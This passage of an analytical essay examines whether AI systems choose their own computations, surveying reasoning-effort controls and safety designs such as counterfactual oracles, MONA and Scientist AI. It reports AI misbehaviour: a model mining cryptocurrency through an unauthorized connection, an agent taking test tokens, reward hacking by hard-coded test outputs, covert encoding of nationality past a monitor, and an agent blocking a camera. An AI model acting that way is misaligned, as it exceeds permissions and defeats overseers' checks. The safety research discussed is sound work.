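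A more serious incident happened while developers at Alibaba were training ROME, a language model that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the company's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. When the traffic kept returning at irregular times, they compared the alerts with their training records. The alerts matched episodes in which ROME was using tools, and the logs showed that it had started the actions itself. Although nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it, ROME had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training.

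The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but they don't show what the actions were instrumental to. Mining took computing power away from training, and they don't report that ROME used the proceeds for anything. Omohundro's argument would apply only if the money helped with some goal, and these tasks were about software. ROME may have been repeating patterns from the code and terminal sessions it had learned from, or trying commands more or less at random, as systems often do early in reinforcement learning. It might also have run other people's code that did the mining without ROME having chosen it. The developers don't say how many episodes there were or provide extracts from the logs, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

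The incident is still important because it shows that an agent in training can misuse real computers without being told to, and that its developers may find out from a firewall instead of from their own measurements. But it doesn't show a reasoner seeking more computation to reason better.

A case from October 2026 fits the idea of an instrumental goal better because, unlike ROME's mining, the model's action served its assigned task. In *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, Dent (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model took tokens from a test version of Ethereum, a blockchain network. Developers use these tokens to try out software, and the tokens normally have no market value. But tokens pay the fees for running programs on Ethereum, so they are closer to computing time than they may seem. A narrow search for a way to finish this one task could have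 led the model to take them, so the case doesn't show that it valued resources in general.

The repeated training runs in Epoch AI's experiment were wasteful and misleading, but the agents were allowed to use those processor hours. The runs support the view that systems use up the computation available to them, but not the stronger claim that they acquire more.

None of these cases comes close to Bostrom's scenario, in which software works out that more computers would improve its answer and then carries out a plan to obtain them. The systems that took unauthorized resources were also agents that could run code, not tools that could only answer questions. Still, the AI Scientist and the OpenAI model took the same general kind of step as Bostrom's software, and more capable agents will probably find more such steps.

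Developers can make the theorem's assumption more realistic by preventing the system from changing the price. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own tools but can't change the separate program that controls its spending. That program also keeps the network off by default and hides its passwords and scoring code from the agent. Once a run reaches its spending limit, the agent stops the next time it calls the language model. It can use up its whole budget, and perhaps go slightly over, but can't raise the limit by editing its own code.

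## Whether competition makes internal choice unavoidable

An agent with a spending limit it can't edit still decides how to use its budget. Developers could remove that freedom too by fixing a program's steps in advance. The argument's fourth premise is that developers who do this will lose to competitors, because systems that choose their own computations give better answers or reach answers with less work.

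### The superset argument

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can decline every action except giving its answer, so it can do everything the tool can, and it can do better where other actions help.

In symbols, let T be the set of policies a tool can follow and A the larger set open to an agent. Every policy in T is also in A, so if V is a policy's average score,

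max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The same holds for internal choice, with fixed sequences of computations as T and all metalevel policies as A.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policy in each set, while a company has to sell whatever policy its training found. It also allows the two best policies to perform equally well, as Branwen acknowledges. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. The proof also assumes that exploring does no serious harm and that the mechanism for choosing uses no resources.

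An agent with too little data can do worse than the tool it contains. Suppose a tool always uses method A, which is right 90% of the time. An agent can use A or method B, which is right 80% of the time, and it tries each on ten practice questions before choosing between them. By luck, B comes out ahead 16% of the time and ties 21% of the time. If the agent breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks B 27% of the time and averages 87.3%. With 100 practice questions for each method, it averages 89.8%, still slightly below the tool's 90%. The tool does better here because its engineers already knew that A was better. If they had relied on the same ten questions, they would have made the same mistakes.

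When the extra option is an improvement, whether it is worth testing depends on how many questions will follow. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 95%, each run of either method costs a cent, and each additional right answer is worth ten cents. Testing both methods on 100 questions costs $2. Switching to B then gains half a cent per question, so the test pays for itself after 400 questions. A company that answers millions of questions a day recovers the $2 almost at once, but someone with a few unusual questions a year may never recover it.

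Exploration can do harm when actions affect the world, so nobody would let a program try bad drug doses on patients. A program that explores a bad line of reasoning usually wastes only computing time. The proof is therefore more convincing for internal actions than for physical ones.

The weakest assumption is that choosing adds no time or expense. Variable-depth networks often save less time than their designers hoped, because a batch has to wait for its slowest token. Reasoning in writing avoids that problem but can be expensive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a 500-token reply costs two cents, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand would add 80 cents.

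The proof applies equally to restrictions that many people expect to survive. An AI without moral constraints can do everything a constrained one can, so by the same reasoning it does at least as well. When a reader raised this kind of objection, Branwen agreed that the proof could be reused this way, but replied that AIs with and without moral constraints might be equally intelligent, whereas many experiments had shown tools to be at a disadvantage. The dispute is then about the size of that disadvantage, which the proof doesn't measure.

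### The case for narrow tools

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the opposite forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes it, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits and that developers are building more reinforcement learning into their systems, but argues that tools for narrow tasks will still win economically.

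The slow adoption of learned query planners gives this forecast some support, and so do the chess networks that store the results of a search. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Agents may be considerably worse in some markets. A bank that has to explain every loan decision could reasonably choose a slightly less accurate program that always takes the same steps.

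Critics of Branwen's essay also objected that most learning happens in large batches before anyone uses the system. Google's collection of translated sentences was hundreds of times larger than the public ones, and far larger than anything a translation app on one phone could ever gather. Makers of self-driving cars likewise collect data from many cars, retrain the software and test each release before installing it, so a car doesn't need to change how it drives based on what it saw earlier that day.

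Branwen replied that another million hours of ordinary highway driving would be almost useless, because accidents come from rare situations that engineers have to look for or simulate. Choosing what to train on also matters more when the collection is very large, since even Google doesn't have the resources to process everything in every way.

As critics point out, a product doesn't have to learn while people are using it. The developer can use batch learning instead, exploring for all its customers and then freezing the network. But a frozen network can still choose its computations during a run, as DeepSeek's R1 does. Batch learning therefore weakens the case for systems that keep changing after release, but hardly affects the case for systems that decide what to compute next.

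### Who decides how long a model thinks

Reasoning models have made this a practical question for the companies that sell them. Every extra token takes time and money, so something has to determine how many tokens each prompt gets.

The user can set the amount of computation with a number. A scheduler can set it based on how busy the servers are, as in the looped models that read prompts less deeply when requests pile up. Or a router, a separate program, can read each message first and decide where to send it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on how hard the message looked, whether the task needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought.

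Like SATzilla, a router chooses before the main work starts, so it can't respond to what the reasoning reveals. If a question looks easy but contains a trap, only a program that watches the work in progress, or the model doing the work, can decide to continue. This is the argument's second premise and the best theoretical reason to give the model the choice.

In 2026, Anthropic moved toward letting its models control how much they think. According to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Claude Opus 4.5 and other older models think at length only if the user sets a token budget. Opus 4.6 still accepts a budget, but AWS recommends "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides whether to think and how much. Opus 4.7 rejects any request that sets a budget.

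Google introduced token budgets with Gemini 2.5, though most of those models controlled their own token use unless the user set a budget. Even then, a model could go over or under it. Gemini 3 replaced budgets with a few named levels but still accepted the old setting. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that requests to the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen fail if they include a budget.

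OpenAI offers effort levels that guide how much its models think, and at each level the models also adapt to the difficulty of the task. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes similar levels for Grok, whose recent models always reason. AWS's *Grok 4.3* describes an earlier model that had a setting called "none".

| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: the user sets a token budget | Claude Fable 5.2: no budget and no off switch; five effort levels, "high" by default |
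| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: a budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens, or the model decides | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: no budget; named levels, "high" by default |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: effort levels, including "none" | GPT-6.2 Astra: effort levels, but not "none" |
| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.3: effort levels, including "none" | Grok 4.7: no off switch; four effort levels, "high" by default |

Some Chinese models have gone the same way. Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning, with maximum effort as the default.

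### What the user still controls

An effort level is a much looser control than a budget. Anthropic calls it "soft guidance" and doesn't promise any particular number of tokens. The only firm limit is a cap on each request's output, including both the reasoning and the answer. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the user pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. When a model uses tools, each request in the series has its own cap, so the cap doesn't limit the total across the series.

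Users have also lost some influence through their prompts. Fable 5.1 usually obeyed an instruction to answer directly without deliberating. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still deliberated when given the same instruction at medium effort or above. At its highest settings, it also sometimes started subagents (additional AI workers) to review its own work on coding tasks, which Fable 5.1 didn't do on the same tasks. These subagents can account for much of a session's cost. The newer model therefore has more kinds of computation to choose from, and users have fewer ways to overrule its choices.

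The model doesn't always choose well when to think. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, at high effort and above it thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Branwen's proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and at these effort levels the model mostly hasn't. Anthropic advises lowering the effort level for easy requests, which gives part of the decision back to the user.

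### Better answers or simpler products

AWS writes that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but gives no figures. Anthropic's published advice compares effort levels. Going from medium to high raised scores on most of its coding and office-work tests, while the next level up raised coding scores only slightly and used many more tokens. Neither comparison shows how the model would score if every question got the same number of tokens.

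The closest controlled evidence comes from smaller models and is mixed. A model in Kassenaar and colleagues' experiment used fewer tokens when it chose its own reasoning mode. But when models divided an exam's budget themselves, they did worse on the longest exams than with an equal split.

Convenience explains part of the change. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presents Google's levels as "simplified parameters". Few customers know whether a question needs 2,000 tokens or 20,000, and a company would rather not explain why the wrong number produced a poor answer. Convenience is a good reason to add a simpler setting, but it doesn't explain why a company would block the old one.

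Training and testing may explain that better. Google warns that token budgets can cause unexpected performance on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the model works best with the settings its developers had in mind. A model with fewer modes can also go wrong in fewer ways. AWS makes a similar argument for Grok 4.3, stating that a model that always reasons behaves more consistently over many steps than one that can skip thinking. That is an argument for less choice, since neither the model nor the user decides whether the model thinks.

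Companies also charge for reasoning tokens, so they earn more from each question when a model uses more of them. None of the documentation suggests that this motivated the change, and a competitor whose model uses fewer tokens can charge less. But the incentive is a reason to want independent measurements before accepting that the new defaults are best for customers.

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether paying for more reasoning helps with trading stocks. They used small models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, and varied only the reasoning level. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model ranked 100 American stocks using either numerical data, news, or news with the companies' names removed. Chen and Wang then simulated buying the top ten, betting against the bottom ten and holding these positions for five days.

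Raising reasoning from the lowest available setting to "low" produced no clear benefit after trading costs in any of the nine combinations of model and data. When Chen and Wang repeated one test three times with DeepSeek's model on the anonymous news, low reasoning reduced returns by about 0.09 percentage points a day compared with no reasoning. Most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small gain, and the results cover only one year and one way of trading.

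The study compares effort levels, not ways of choosing them, but it shows that a model may lack information it needs to choose well. During a run, a model can often detect that a mathematics problem is hard and that more work is helping, but it can't detect whether more thought about a stock will improve the result, which comes days later and mostly reflects chance. The trader can measure this over a year and turn the reasoning down, so on tasks like this the user has better information than the model about the value of computation.

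### How far the market has gone

The logical argument that internal choice is unavoidable covers only the best possible policies, and even there a policy without internal choice could do equally well. The claim does describe the market for the most capable general-purpose models well. Four competing developers have arrived at nearly the same design, in which the model decides how much to think and the user picks a rough level. The evidence that they chose this design because it gives better answers is weaker than their agreement suggests.

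The trend is much less complete for cheaper models and simpler tasks. A company that sorts millions of emails, for example, has little need for a model that reasons about each one. OpenAI still lets users turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, and suggests doing so for uses such as voice, quick lookups and classification when speed is critical. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists adaptive thinking as "always on" for Opus 5.5 but not for the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does almost no thinking unless the user asks for more.

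Competition also hasn't forced users to let these models act. Developers building on Fable 5.2 can forbid all tool calls with a single setting, though they can't force the model to call a tool, because it now makes that choice. When tool calls are forbidden, the model still decides how to reason but returns only text.

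## Safety proposals based on bounded and short-sighted search

Models that choose their own computations may still be safe. The simplest argument is that Branwen's examples are harmless. A program that picks its training examples or tunes a learning rate is far from autonomous, and nearly all the examples are of that kind. Companies can even let a program act without approval if it can take only a few kinds of action. Trading firms run software that buys and sells shares faster than anyone could approve the orders, but the software can do little besides place and cancel orders.

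This is right about most of the examples, but it depends on somebody keeping the list of acceptable actions short. Such a list is much harder to write for a program that manages a department than for a trading program. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also argues that developers' wanting a system to stay tool-like may not be enough, because AIs become "more driven" as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. This shows that training can reward the wrong thing, but it is weaker evidence of drive.

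Several researchers have therefore looked for designs that would stay safe even if the system searched very well.

### What a designer can limit

| What is limited | Danger it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as time, computing power and network access | The system takes over machines, or makes plans that need a lot of computation | A harmful action that takes few resources |
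| Horizon, or how far ahead results count | The system does something now in order to gain control later | Harm that pays off within a single step |
| Subject of the objective, or what the score depends on | The system changes the world to get a better score | Accidental side effects of its computation |
| Memory, or what persists between questions | The system spreads a plan over many questions | A plan that fits within one question, or notes stored elsewhere |

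None of these limits can replace the others. A program that runs for one minute and keeps no data afterward could still send a harmful email in that minute.

### Services with bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people could get everything they want from advanced AI through a large collection of services, such as translating, designing and proving theorems. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could keep growing without any system rewriting itself.

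Drexler thinks a stronger optimizer is less likely to find a perverse plan when its task is bounded, though many people fear the opposite. If developers penalize a system for the computation it uses and train it hard, training removes whatever doesn't help with the task. Such a system would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can set the penalty above the real price of computing to keep the system focused.

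Developers can also control what goes in and out of a component, even if they don't understand what happens inside it. For example, they can withhold information so that the component can't pass it on. Other programs can monitor which services the component uses, and raise an alarm if a system that organizes food production starts requesting instructions for making nerve toxins.

A deadline can remove the incentive to acquire resources. Suppose a service has 60 seconds to answer, and taking over a second computer of equal speed would use up 40 of them. It could then run both computers for 20 seconds, which equals 40 seconds of work on one, so it would do better to spend all 60 seconds working on its own machine. Taking over the second computer helps only if the deadline is longer than 80 seconds. But a more capable program might need only one second to take it over, and then the 60-second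 deadline would no longer remove the incentive.

A more basic problem is that a system made of bounded parts can itself be unbounded. Imagine a service that reads a goal and a progress report and suggests the next step within a minute. Another service carries out the step, and a third updates the report. A few lines of code run all three in a loop for as long as a company's profits keep rising. The services keep no memory between calls, but the report preserves the plan, and nothing limits the number of calls. The system therefore has a long horizon, a memory and an objective about the world. Many current AI agents work roughly like this, with one language model doing all three jobs.

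Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. But he argues that this is easier to prevent with stable parts that people can test separately than with a single system that modifies itself. His argument is convincing for a short loop that anyone can read, but less so if an AI writes the loop, and in both cases the limits have to cover the whole system.

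Language models have also weakened a limit that Drexler expected to hold without anyone imposing it. He thought broad ability would come from combining specialized systems, and that each system would reliably lack skills far from its task, such as theorem proving in a vision system. Instead, developers trained single models that can translate, prove theorems and write code. A translation service built on such a model has a bounded task but very broad skills. Removing the extra skills might make it worse at translating, because translation also draws on knowledge of the world.

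### An oracle rewarded when nobody reads its answer

In this debate, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants reward and could write an answer that would persuade people to release it. They try to make such an answer useless to it. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

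1. Someone asks about a quantity that will be measurable later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random process decides whether to erase it. This happens rarely.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the process erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

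The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its answer affects its reward only when nobody reads the answer. If F is the quantity being estimated and E is the event that the answer is erased unread, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given E.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on imaginary companies whose profits respond to forecasts. One such company might earn 6 without a forecast, but 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast is accurate only because publishing it raises the profit by 75%.

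The counterfactual oracle answers 6. Suppose its penalty is the square of its error and the process erases one answer in 100. Answering 10.5 would then lose about 0.2 points per question on average (0.01 × 4.5²), while answering 6 would lose nothing.

Once people read the forecast of 6, however, the profit is 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. In the experiment, which had 26 companies, the oracle's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For some questions, people want a forecast that leaves out its own effect. A warning about a disaster should describe what will happen if nobody heeds it, but an investor would probably prefer a forecast of the real profit.

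The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in 100 is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. People also have to be able to check the answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment without having seen the oracle's advice. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning. People then lose no real answers, but they have to trust the system's model of a world they never observe.

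The counterfactual oracle can search without restriction, which is attractive if internal choice improves answers. But the design works only if the answer is the oracle's sole influence on the world. An oracle that can run code on the internet while forecasting a company's profit could predict zero and set up a program to sabotage the company, which would earn it a perfect score if its answer were erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle is perfectly isolated. An objective that is safe for an isolated system may therefore be dangerous for one whose computations have side effects.

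They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Here too, answers that are safe separately might be harmful together, and two oracles that each choose from 32 answers can produce 1,024 pairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, so that the oracles have no reason to cooperate.

### Approval in place of outcomes

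Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit the horizon of training instead. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, when the hack takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains it to increase only

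rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Aᵢ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer understands why they are a good idea.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose that trivial tests earn 0.9 and make it easy to earn 1.0 for the code, while thorough tests earn 0.95 but the code then earns only 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards and favors the trivial tests, 1.9 to 1.55. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, so it favors the thorough ones. The experiment's results fit this pattern, with ordinary training leading to a higher measured reward but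 worse code, according to separate tests the model hadn't written.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly convey the nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without it.

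The third test was a small grid puzzle where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole and collected the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterward. When the researchers had a frozen model complete the loan decision and used its result as the approval, the hidden hints came back. The model being trained learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to the profitable decision.

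Training on a myopic objective could still produce a network that plans further ahead, perhaps even a mesa-optimizer with a goal of its own. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create for multi-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model tried such hacks during training but didn't learn to use them. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a model that already had long-term goals from earlier training would behave.

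MONA also doesn't limit the search within a step. The model could hack the tests in a single step by writing code that recognizes each one and returns the expected answer. It even has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want each step to be too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage. This could be very restrictive for an agent with internet access, since a single web request can sometimes delete a page. If a step is a whole day of research, MONA offers little protection.

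Limiting the horizon can also reduce performance. AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA keeps a system from learning strategies that people can't understand, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor well enough. Training for results will often produce higher scores, so competition may discourage companies from using MONA just when it becomes necessary. But the programming experiment shows that a higher score doesn't always mean better work.

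### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two separate parts, a world model that produces theories to explain data and an inference engine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors.

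In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a more detailed design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The system works in four stages:

1. Software labels the training data. A claim on a website becomes "this author wrote X on this date", while a measurement or a proof can count as a fact. The system should then learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them.
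2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the data.
3. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely they are and combines the results.
4. Ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. It withholds any answer that the Predictor expects to increase the risk of a specified harm by too much.

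The Explainer makes internal choices about which ideas to consider. The safety argument depends on a property of training that the researchers call consequence invariance, which means that the results of releasing an answer never affect the training of the Predictor that gave it. The Predictor can forecast that an announcement would cause a bank run, but training doesn't reward it for causing or preventing one. Separate code handles web searches and other tool use, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says people will be able to audit that code.

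As with MONA, training could still produce a network with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that this is very unlikely, and prove that under their assumptions

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If we sorted randomly initialized networks into groups with similar prediction error, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training could multiply this share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might have to get 100 harmful messages past the safety check for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

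Bengio and colleagues say this number is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume the mistakes are independent. This matters because the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a network uses the same weights for every judgment. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognize manipulative flattery, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R should be small, but nobody can calculate either for a real network.

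The safety check also has to deal with harm that builds up over many answers. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose p starts at 0.1%, and the check allows any answer that raises the log-odds by less than 0.1. An answer that raises them by 0.05 increases p to only 0.105%. But if 100 such answers have effects that add up, the log-odds rise by 5 and p reaches about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that designers must separately show that the whole series is safe. Designers could set a limit on total risk and divide it among the answers. The check would then block more of the useful answers, and it might need a record of earlier ones even though the Predictor has no memory.

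LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the probabilities, but customers who want a job done would still notice withheld answers and missing tools. LawZero is also now researching agents built on top of the Predictor, and the safety argument doesn't cover them.

### How far the designs have been tested

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models, but only on two-step tasks and with a model far weaker than today's best. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle was a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, too small to manipulate anyone. Their experiment confirms which behavior the reward trains, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent oracle would be safe.

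Parts of Drexler's proposal, such as spending limits and separately tested components, are in everyday use. His larger claim, that a collection of services could do everything a superhuman agent could while remaining bounded, is still a forecast.

The full Scientist AI exists only as a design. Bengio and colleagues list what the labeling software must do but don't have a finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, which it will use to train and test core components at scale. A LawZero experiment found that language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect when researchers have disturbed the models' internal numbers. This may help show whether models can recognize that they are in training, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

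Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to test their theorem's assumptions. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting points, then search for dangerous ones among those with similar prediction error. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.
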